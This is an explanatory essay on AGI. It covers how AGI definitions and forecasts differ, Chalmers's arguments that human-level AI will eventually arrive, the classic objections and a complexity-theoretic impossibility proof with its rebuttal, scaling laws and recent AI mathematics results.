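# Is artificial general intelligence certain, and how soon could AI match people at cognitive work?

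## What AGI means, and what it would take for it to be guaranteed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a predicted kind of artificial intelligence that would do at least as well as people at cognitive tasks in general, not just at some of them. A cognitive task is work that takes thinking but no physical action, such as writing, programming, planning or proving a theorem. Several large AI companies openly pursue AGI. Forecasts of its arrival range from the next few years to the next century, and some people doubt it will come at all. Part of this disagreement is about words. Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" can mean quite different machines, and people easily go from saying that AGI is possible to saying that it is coming, and then that it is certain.

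The systems that prompt these forecasts start out as a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the network works through an enormous amount of text, predicting the next fragment of each passage, and after each guess the training program adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more common. A finished model can also use extra computing power to work through a problem before it answers, which is called test-time compute. Developers then wrap the model in software, called scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run programs, keep notes and work toward a goal for hours. A model working in this way is called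 an agent. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it loses whatever falls outside unless the scaffolding saves it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and scaffolding as the four drivers of progress, and reports that all four are still working.

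### Where each definition sets the bar

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to paid work, and "most" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the wage bill. The company now relies less on the term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in April 2026 that focus more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

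*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against the human mind rather than the economy. It sets the bar at the abilities of a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and uses tests that psychologists developed for people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites the resulting scores of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 57% for its GPT-5 (2025), with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

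Surveys have used other terms. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and got answers from 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Neither definition excludes physical work such as surgery and house wiring, so both set a much higher threshold than AGI in the cognitive sense. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and requires only that machines beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A machine that failed at one task in twenty could meet this definition but not the 2024 one.

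*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no definite meaning, because people differ in ability, schooling and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. This is a fair objection to the phrase alone, but a definition can supply the missing details. The best example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong prediction records). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. A system three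 times as expensive as a person could therefore count as AGI under the panel's definition, but not as HLMI.

One forecasting group has more or less given up on the word. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones, most of them about the work of AI companies themselves:

- An **Automated Coder** is AI so good at programming that, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put it, the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work.
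- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** meets a similar test for research. The company would sooner rely on it alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In practice this means that, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.
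- **Superintelligence** is much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The group asks for a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

These tests depend on what a company would choose, which is hard to know in advance. Forecasters therefore usually use a proxy called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he required from three years to one after a single impressive model.

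### A theorem prover that cannot run an office

A system that can prove famous theorems but can't run a small office for a month is a good test of the definitions of AGI, because its abilities are so uneven and because something close to it exists. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but their record on everyday management is much poorer.

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents on real businesses, put an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and too much bread on some days and none on others. An Andon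 Labs employee blamed the context window, because Mona had no record of old orders once they dropped out of it. After about a month the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. It was still unprofitable in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days.

Newer models have the same problem. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest models available each started five online businesses at the end of November 2026, and all fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports 12 sales and $2,742 in losses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few human founders turn a profit in 77 hours and the test included none for comparison. Results are also much better in simulation. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench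 2*, where a model manages an imaginary vending-machine business for a year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average over five runs. So the office failure may have come more from poor memory and the messiness of dealing with real suppliers and customers than from poor business sense. Whatever the cause, the imagined system gets very different verdicts.

| Threshold | Does the theorem prover reach it? |
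|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not. Proofs are a sliver of paid work, and a system that cannot manage a month alone is hardly "highly autonomous". |
| HLMI, as a machine better at every task | No. One failure is enough. |
| Full automation of labor | No. Office manager is an occupation. |
| The expert panel's AGI | Unclear. It depends on how one cuts office work into tasks. |
| Automated Coder | Possibly. Offices do not come into it. |
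| Superhuman AI Researcher | Possibly, if it is also good at choosing experiments. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No, unless the weakness touches very few remote jobs. |

The panel's definition gives the most awkward result. An office manager orders supplies, pays invoices, books rooms and answers mail. The system might beat a very good manager at nine in ten of those tasks when they are taken one at a time, yet fail to run the office because it cannot coordinate them for four weeks. It would still meet the definition read literally, though most people would say it could not do the job.

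When people agree on what a system can and cannot do but disagree about whether it is AGI, more data about the system would not settle the dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a real example. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Few people contested how the model behaved, and the dispute that followed was largely over whether that behavior counted as general intelligence. A forecast of AGI is therefore of little use unless it specifies the threshold a system must meet to count as AGI.

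### Existing is one thing, wide use another

A capability can exist inside one company for months before anyone else uses it, and years can pass before it changes how people work. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in products, and both from its measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 can therefore both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, the productivity gains took two to four decades to show across whole sectors. The gap can also be short, as it was when ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months.

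Feasibility is easy to confuse with adoption. Sarma and colleagues, in a text largely drafted by language models, write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, but the survey's instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents may have made the same mistake. They put even odds on HLMI by 2047 and on full automation of labor only by 2116, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, and they list this confusion among the possible causes.

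### Four claims that pass for one

To say that AGI is possible is to say that the laws of nature allow it. The claim doesn't predict when or whether anyone will build AGI, and one working example would prove it. The usual argument for it is that the human brain, a physical object, already does the tasks AGI would have to do.

The claim that AGI will come eventually is much stronger, because it also depends on what people do. They have to keep working on AGI until it exists, and no defeater may stop them for good. A defeater is anything that would prevent the development of AGI, such as a war, a ban or a lack of money. No single year can refute this prediction, so it is easy to keep believing, but evidence can still count against it. Such evidence could be a worldwide ban that lasts for generations, decades of heavy spending without progress, or the discovery that some mental ability needs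 a machine nobody could build.

A prediction that AGI will arrive by a certain date can be proved wrong, provided that the forecaster has said what would count as AGI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates that prediction precisely enough to be proved wrong, and gives it a probability of about 6%. The post also criticizes the company for making no intermediate predictions, which would give people a way to test the forecast before its final date. For example, if a forecast implies that agents will manage week-long projects by next summer, their failure to do so would be early evidence against it.

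Another claim is that AGI will come from present methods, meaning larger and better versions of pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolding. Evidence would count against this claim if some necessary ability failed to improve over several generations of models while spending on them kept rising. Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon, finds two limitations "especially plausible", one in learning continuously on the job and the other in learning from little data. This claim can also be true or false independently of the others. Present methods might be good enough, but a war might keep anyone from finishing the work. Or present methods might stall in 2028 and a new method might produce AGI in 2030.

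### How to read a date

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution rather than a single year. For each year, the distribution gives the probability that the event will have happened by then. The median is the year when that probability reaches 50%. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is five years after the 10% date but more than fifty years before the 90% date, so reporting only 2032 would hide how widely his forecast is spread.

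Because the tail is so long, the most likely single year (the mode) is earlier than the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their *AI 2027* scenario in the year they thought most likely. Many readers mistook it for the date they expected, and they later added a note that their medians were somewhat later.

Many forecasts are also conditional, which means that they hold only if something else does. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. To remove the "if", multiply by 0.8:

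- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057 rather than 2050. This estimate is rough because the inputs are medians over many people, not one person's beliefs. Headlines tend to give the 2050 date without the condition.

The survey by Grace and colleagues also set a condition. It told respondents to suppose that science continues "without major negative disruption" when dating HLMI. Its method adds a less visible assumption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a gamma curve to each set of three points and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always rises toward 100%, so it leaves no chance that HLMI never arrives. Because the method assumes eventual arrival, the resulting median cannot be evidence that HLMI is bound to arrive, whatever it is worth as an estimate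 of timing. The dates also depend on how the question is phrased. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

AGI is guaranteed only if its probability is 100% with no conditions attached, meaning that nothing could possibly prevent it. Falling short of that tells us almost nothing about when AGI might arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 30% chance that someone builds AGI and, if nobody does, a 1% chance that something ends the effort forever. AGI is then more likely than not within two years and about 98% likely in the long run, but it isn't guaranteed because the effort could end first.

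Some of the forecasters with the shortest timelines clearly don't think AGI is guaranteed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they urge the industry to pause, or at least to slow down substantially, which would be pointless if they believed that nothing could stop the development.

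## The argument that human-level AI is possible and will come eventually

The brain's example supports the claim that AGI is possible, but predicting that people will build it takes further premises. The philosopher David Chalmers sets these out with unusual care in *The Singularity* (2010). The paper is mainly about a later step, from human-level AI to something far more intelligent, but human-level AI has to exist first. Chalmers counts an AI as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and he gives two arguments that such an AI will exist.

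### Copying the brain, or repeating what evolution did

One argument goes through brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce, approximately, how a person behaves. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
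4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. Hearts and livers are machines in this sense, and the brain is also an organ. An emulation of a brain would be human-level AI almost by definition, since whatever reproduces human behavior does what people do.

The argument depends much more on the premise about capacity. Chalmers supports it partly with physics, since a computer can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and partly with the steady progress of science in understanding and simulating living things. The physics shows only that emulating a brain is possible in principle. A brain contains on the order of 10^26 atoms, so storing a single byte about each would take around 100 trillion terabytes. Any practical emulation would have to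 leave out nearly all of that detail, and nobody knows how much it could leave out and still behave like a person. The belief that people will find out rests on the record of scientific progress, which is decent evidence but not a guarantee.

The other argument starts from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, people can produce human-level AI before long.
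3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution produced human-level intelligence through variation and selection, without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could answer that evolution needed a miracle, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers excludes these possibilities by tightening the premise to specify that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so the critic has to deny the premise openly.

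The most serious of these worries is that evolution may have been lucky. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. But human engineers have a working example to study, which evolution lacked, and they don't have to copy it. Besides emulation, Chalmers lists artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program by hand as possible routes, and doubts only that the last is likely to succeed.

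### Where "possible" turns into "will happen"

Neither argument contains a premise that people will keep trying to build AI. Chalmers covers this by including the words "absent defeaters" in his conclusion. In a footnote, he assumes that anyone with a capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favorable circumstances will use the capacity. A defeater is anything that prevents this. It can be motivational, such as a loss of interest or a ban on the work, or situational, such as a nuclear war that destroys the laboratories. With defeaters excluded, the step from being able to build AI to building it is true by definition.

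Chalmers defines a defeater as something that keeps people from using a capacity they have. If he had counted anything that stops AI from coming, his conclusion that AI will come unless there are defeaters would be trivially true. If AGI never arrives because it is too hard for anyone to build, his premise about capacity is false, and no defeater is involved.

Limits on resources are hard to classify. If emulating a brain took more electricity than the world can generate, one could say either that people lack the capacity or that they have it but face unfavorable circumstances. Chalmers notes the problem and says it matters little for his purposes. There would be no AI either way, so anyone making an unconditional prediction has to allow for both risks.

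The argument therefore moves from "possible" to "will happen" in two steps. The premise about capacity moves it from what is possible in principle to what people can actually do, and the defeater clause moves it from what they can do to what they will do. The argument leaves open how likely defeaters such as regulation or a lack of money are, which is an empirical question. Most of the famous objections are about whether a machine could match the brain at all.

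### Gödel, tacit skill and understanding

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can equal a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea in two books. Kurt Gödel showed that for any machine that proves statements of arithmetic by fixed rules and never proves a falsehood, one can construct a statement that amounts to "this machine will never prove this statement". If the machine proved it, the statement would be false, so the machine can't prove it, which makes it true. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true, and can do the same for any other machine of this kind. The argument still has defenders. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites it as a reason to think that mathematical insight goes beyond algorithms.

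But the person knows the statement is true only if they know that the machine never proves a falsehood. They may well know this about a short list of rules, but they could hardly know it about a machine as complicated as a brain, and real people contradict themselves anyway. They can safely say that if the machine is consistent, the statement is true, but the machine can prove that too. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) recounts that mathematicians including Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman worried that claims of this kind depend on infallible humans, and it offers a theorem meant to avoid that assumption.

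Chalmers argues that human-level AI could still be possible even if Penrose is right. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but these are still physical, and engineers could in principle build devices that use them. An ordinary computer would never be enough, but some other machine might be. To rule out every machine, a critic has to hold that something nonphysical helps control the brain and that nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for this much stronger claim. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

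The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of what experts know can't be captured in explicit rules, so an AI built from such rules would lack it. A driver who corrects a skid, or a nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse, acts on know-how they couldn't fully put into words. But a machine doesn't have to work by explicit rules. Chalmers points out that the brain itself may be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as neural networks do. Today's language models are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules. Dreyfus's objection therefore counts heavily against building AI from explicit rules, but much less against AI in general. It leaves open whether a machine can pick up tacit skill without a body and years of practice. An emulation would inherit the skill of the person it copied, but a language model has to learn it from data.

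John Searle raised a different kind of objection, granting that a machine could perform like a person but denying that this would give it a mind. He imagined somebody who knows no Chinese shut in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. Readers outside think a fluent speaker wrote the replies, although the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

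Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the dispute aside in his prediction by measuring intelligence entirely by behavior. The definitions of AGI that companies and forecasters use are also largely behavioral. If the room gave legal advice as good as a lawyer's, it would meet the threshold for legal work whether or not anything in it understood the law. Searle's argument matters a great deal for whether an AI could be conscious, but it would affect performance only if some tasks require understanding. AI would then fail at those tasks, and testing could reveal the failures.

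### Explanations that nobody has thought of yet

The physicist David Deutsch is an unusual critic of AGI research because he accepts that AGI is possible and will come. In an essay carried by the Oxford Martin School, he writes that the field "has made no progress whatever" in six decades. But he also argues that AGI is possible because computation is universal, meaning that a computer can in principle emulate, to any desired precision, anything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. The blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) observes that the brain's example would have been enough to show that AGI is possible.

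Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, and saw no sign that it was imminent. Deutsch emphasizes that people create explanations. The editor's introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) explains that he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are bold guesses that evidence can test but not supply. For example, nobody could have obtained a theory of gravity by summarizing a long list of falling objects. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Creative blocks*, Deutsch argues that programmers cannot specify the ability to create explanations as they specify everything else a program does. They can tell a chess program what counts as winning, but they can't describe in advance an explanation that no one has thought of. If he is right, better performance at specified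 tasks brings AGI no closer.

A commenter on *Creative blocks* replied that creativity has to be a form of search, guided by experience with similar problems, so better methods of search and learning do count as progress. Chalmers's arguments suggest another reply, that evolution produced the ability to explain things without a theory of explanation, and a brain emulation would copy that ability without anyone specifying it. Not knowing how people create explanations may therefore delay AGI, but it can't make AGI impossible.

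The claim of "no progress whatever" has also become hard to defend now that AI systems solve long-open mathematical problems with proofs nobody had thought of. But people posed those problems, and a program can check a formal proof, so the work is still closer to chess than to inventing a new theory of gravity.

### If intelligence is many things

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, objects to ranking minds on one scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly sees intelligence as a bundle of many abilities, so he thinks "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He also denies that general-purpose minds exist, because engineers always face tradeoffs and a machine that does everything will do each thing less well than a machine built for it.

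Kelly may well be right that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, but this weakens the case for human-level AI less than it seems to. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and more. Every major-league center fielder is still better at it than the blogger, because they are better at each of those skills. Chalmers shows that even his more ambitious argument can do without a single measure of intelligence, by using specific capacities such as programming ability. Definitions of AGI that rely on lists of tasks don't need such a measure either. Tradeoffs between abilities need not prevent AGI, because it only has to match people, who face tradeoffs too. It doesn't have to beat every specialized machine, and it could itself consist of many specialized machines working together.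 If Kelly is right, AI will probably overtake people in one ability after another rather than all at once, which fits the uneven abilities of AI systems in 2026.

His point about memory and time is better, because it challenges the premise about capacity. The theory of universal computation, he notes, assumes unlimited amounts of both, which real computers lack. Two very different machines may be able to run the same process, yet one could take a year to do what the other does in a second. Kelly concludes that only something very like brain tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed, and that the closer engineers come to real tissue, the more sensible it becomes just to have a baby. This is a serious problem for emulation, but less so for a machine that does the same work by other means. Kelly half admits this when he points out that airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

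An objection to AGI that rests on a word like "intelligence" will be as vague as the word. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, recommends computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much work problems take, as a firmer basis for judging what AI can do. One group of researchers has used it to try to prove that AGI is out of reach.

### A theorem against learning to be human

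In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation, and that a program which behaves like a person therefore exists in principle. But they deny that anyone could find such a program by learning from data. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that such possibility has no practical use.

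Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Her program has to fit into a limited amount of memory. A situation *s* is a string of *n* ones and zeros, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B_s* contains those that a person might show in that situation. Her task is to find a program *A* for which

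Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The program must choose a humanlike behavior slightly more often than blind guessing would. If 2 behaviors out of 100 are humanlike, guessing succeeds 2% of the time. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. With a margin of 1/*n*² and situations of 100 digits, a success rate of 2.01% would be enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to produce such a program every time, as long as her chance of doing so isn't negligible.

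The theorem is that no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30. The proof borrows a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies strings, each with a yes or no attached, and promises that one of two things is true: either a small, efficient program predicts every answer, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable. The rest goes by contradiction:

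1. Suppose a tractable method could do Dr. Ingenia's task.
2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if the strings were situations and the answers were human behavior.
3. Let it produce several programs, test them on fresh data and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is none.
5. This would solve an intractable problem tractably, so the supposed method cannot exist.

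The result assumes, roughly, that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, even by a method that makes random choices. Most experts believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly.

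Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step where the method receives the data from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those data may have nothing to do with people, so a method could learn human behavior very well and still fail on them, which removes the contradiction. The proof rules out only a method that can learn from *any* data an efficient process could generate, and researchers have long known that no such method exists. For example, nobody expects a learning program to predict the output of a good cryptographic scrambler.

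Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behavior in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn whether a picture is darker than medium gray. Those tasks are learnable because their data have structure, and human behavior has structure too. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow grammar.

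This also undoes the claim that real engineers must face a harder task than Dr. Ingenia. Her perfect data make her task easier than theirs, but the proof also requires her method to work on every possible kind of data, which makes it harder. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the built-in biases of learning methods toward certain patterns, because the right bias can make an otherwise hopeless search easy.

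Guerzhoy's reply refutes the theorem as a proof about AGI, but it doesn't show that human behavior is learnable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that possibility in principle doesn't give anyone a practical method. But even a repaired theorem might not apply to AGI, since most definitions require work as good as a person's, and a machine can do good work in a very unhuman way.

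Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that evolution, a physical process, has already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either the conjecture about hard problems is false or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. This is a problem for anyone who thinks no physical process could produce such beings in reasonable time. It is less of a problem for someone who objects only to learning from records of human behavior, because evolution had no such records.

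### Why no date follows

If Chalmers's premises are true, then either someone builds human-level AI or some obstacle, which he calls a defeater, prevents it. Anyone who expects AGI never to arrive has to reject a premise or name a defeater that will last. Rejecting the brain emulation argument isn't enough, because the evolution argument leaves other routes open. Both arguments fail, however, if the brain depends on something no machine could have.

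The argument still falls well short of a guarantee, because small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 95% sure a machine could match the brain, 90% sure that people would then gain the capacity to build one, and 90% sure that nothing would then stop them for good. The chance that AGI comes by this route is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%.

The argument gives no date because nothing in it measures speed. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries. Evolution took more than three billion years to get from the first life to people, and foresight should make engineers faster, but we can't infer from the premises how much faster. If they are a million times as fast, the job takes about 3,000 years, and if they are a hundred million times as fast, it takes about 30. Chalmers based his own dates on the history of AI and its many disappointed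 hopes. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

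## Whether present methods can reach general intelligence

Chalmers's arguments leave several routes to human-level AI open, but the large AI companies are relying mostly on one, which is to pretrain a neural network and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The scaling hypothesis is that systems built in broadly the present way will reach human-level performance across cognitive tasks with more computing power (compute), more data and more reinforcement learning, without any new basic discovery.

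The word "broadly" is open to argument, because engineers constantly improve their methods and there is no agreed line between an improvement and a discovery. Sarma and colleagues list the dispute over scaling and architecture as one of three that divide forecasters. The hypothesis is about what would happen if the world could supply enough chips and electricity, and whether it can is a separate question.

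### What a scaling law predicts

The oldest evidence for the hypothesis is that a language model's prediction error falls in a very regular way as developers enlarge the model and its training data. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next fragment a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

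*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and *D* is the number of text fragments it trains on. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text is, so no model should get below it. The other two terms are the loss added because the network and its data are finite. For the group's own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 1.4 trillion fragments, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. A network ten times as large, trained on ten times the data, would take about a hundred times the compute and reach 1.81. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely fragments, and a loss of 1.81 to choosing among about six.

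A company can use such a law to estimate a model's loss before it pays for the training. But buyers care about what a model can do, and the formula contains no term for any particular ability. As an invented example, suppose that one fragment in a million is the answer to a hard problem, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% chance to giving it near certainty. Its loss would fall by less than 0.000005, so a model could gain the ability, or fail to gain it, without a visible change in the loss curve.

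A system that gets each step of a long task right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per step it does so 90% of the time. A small drop in error can therefore produce a sudden jump in what a system can do, and the scaling law for loss doesn't show where those jumps occur. The law also covers only pretraining. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and researchers haven't tested any scaling law for these methods as widely. Predicting human-level work from falling loss means extrapolating from past models, which did gain abilities as their loss fell.

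### The 2025 survey

Many AI researchers are not convinced by that extrapolation. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and also surveyed the wider field (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The survey had 475 participants, and 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*). More than 60% thought that a system with humanlike reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working with explicit rules and logic. At the society's 2025 conference, Sublime called deep neural networks poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations (*The AI Race*, 2025).

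It is easy to read too much into the 76%. The question was about scaling present approaches, so someone who expected AGI by 2030 from a new idea could have answered "very unlikely". Two thirds of the participants worked in universities, which do not train the largest models. Participants could also choose which topics to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) notes that only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, and warns of the resulting bias. The 76% may likewise be a share of fewer than 475 people.

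Since then AI has improved faster than most of those respondents probably expected. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that in 2024 the best models could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by autumn 2026 they were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

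That doesn't prove the 76% wrong. Some respondents would count the new emphasis on reinforcement learning as scaling, while others would call it the ingredient they thought was missing. Supporters of symbolic methods can also claim some credit, since a wholly symbolic program checked the most famous proofs of 2026.

### Three mathematical results and an old objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". A similar objection today is that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written. Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so many fields had never connected two of them to make a discovery. Mathematics is a good test of this objection because a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written, and people can check whether the proof is right.

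In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that move each point of a space to another by polynomial formulas. Near any point, such a map stretches or squeezes volume by some factor. According to the conjecture, if that factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo the map. The map Alpöge found with the model meets this condition but cannot be undone. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians have since verified the result. Checking it takes little more than multiplying out the formulas and finding two points that land in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that verification is extremely quick, but that a brute-force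 search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

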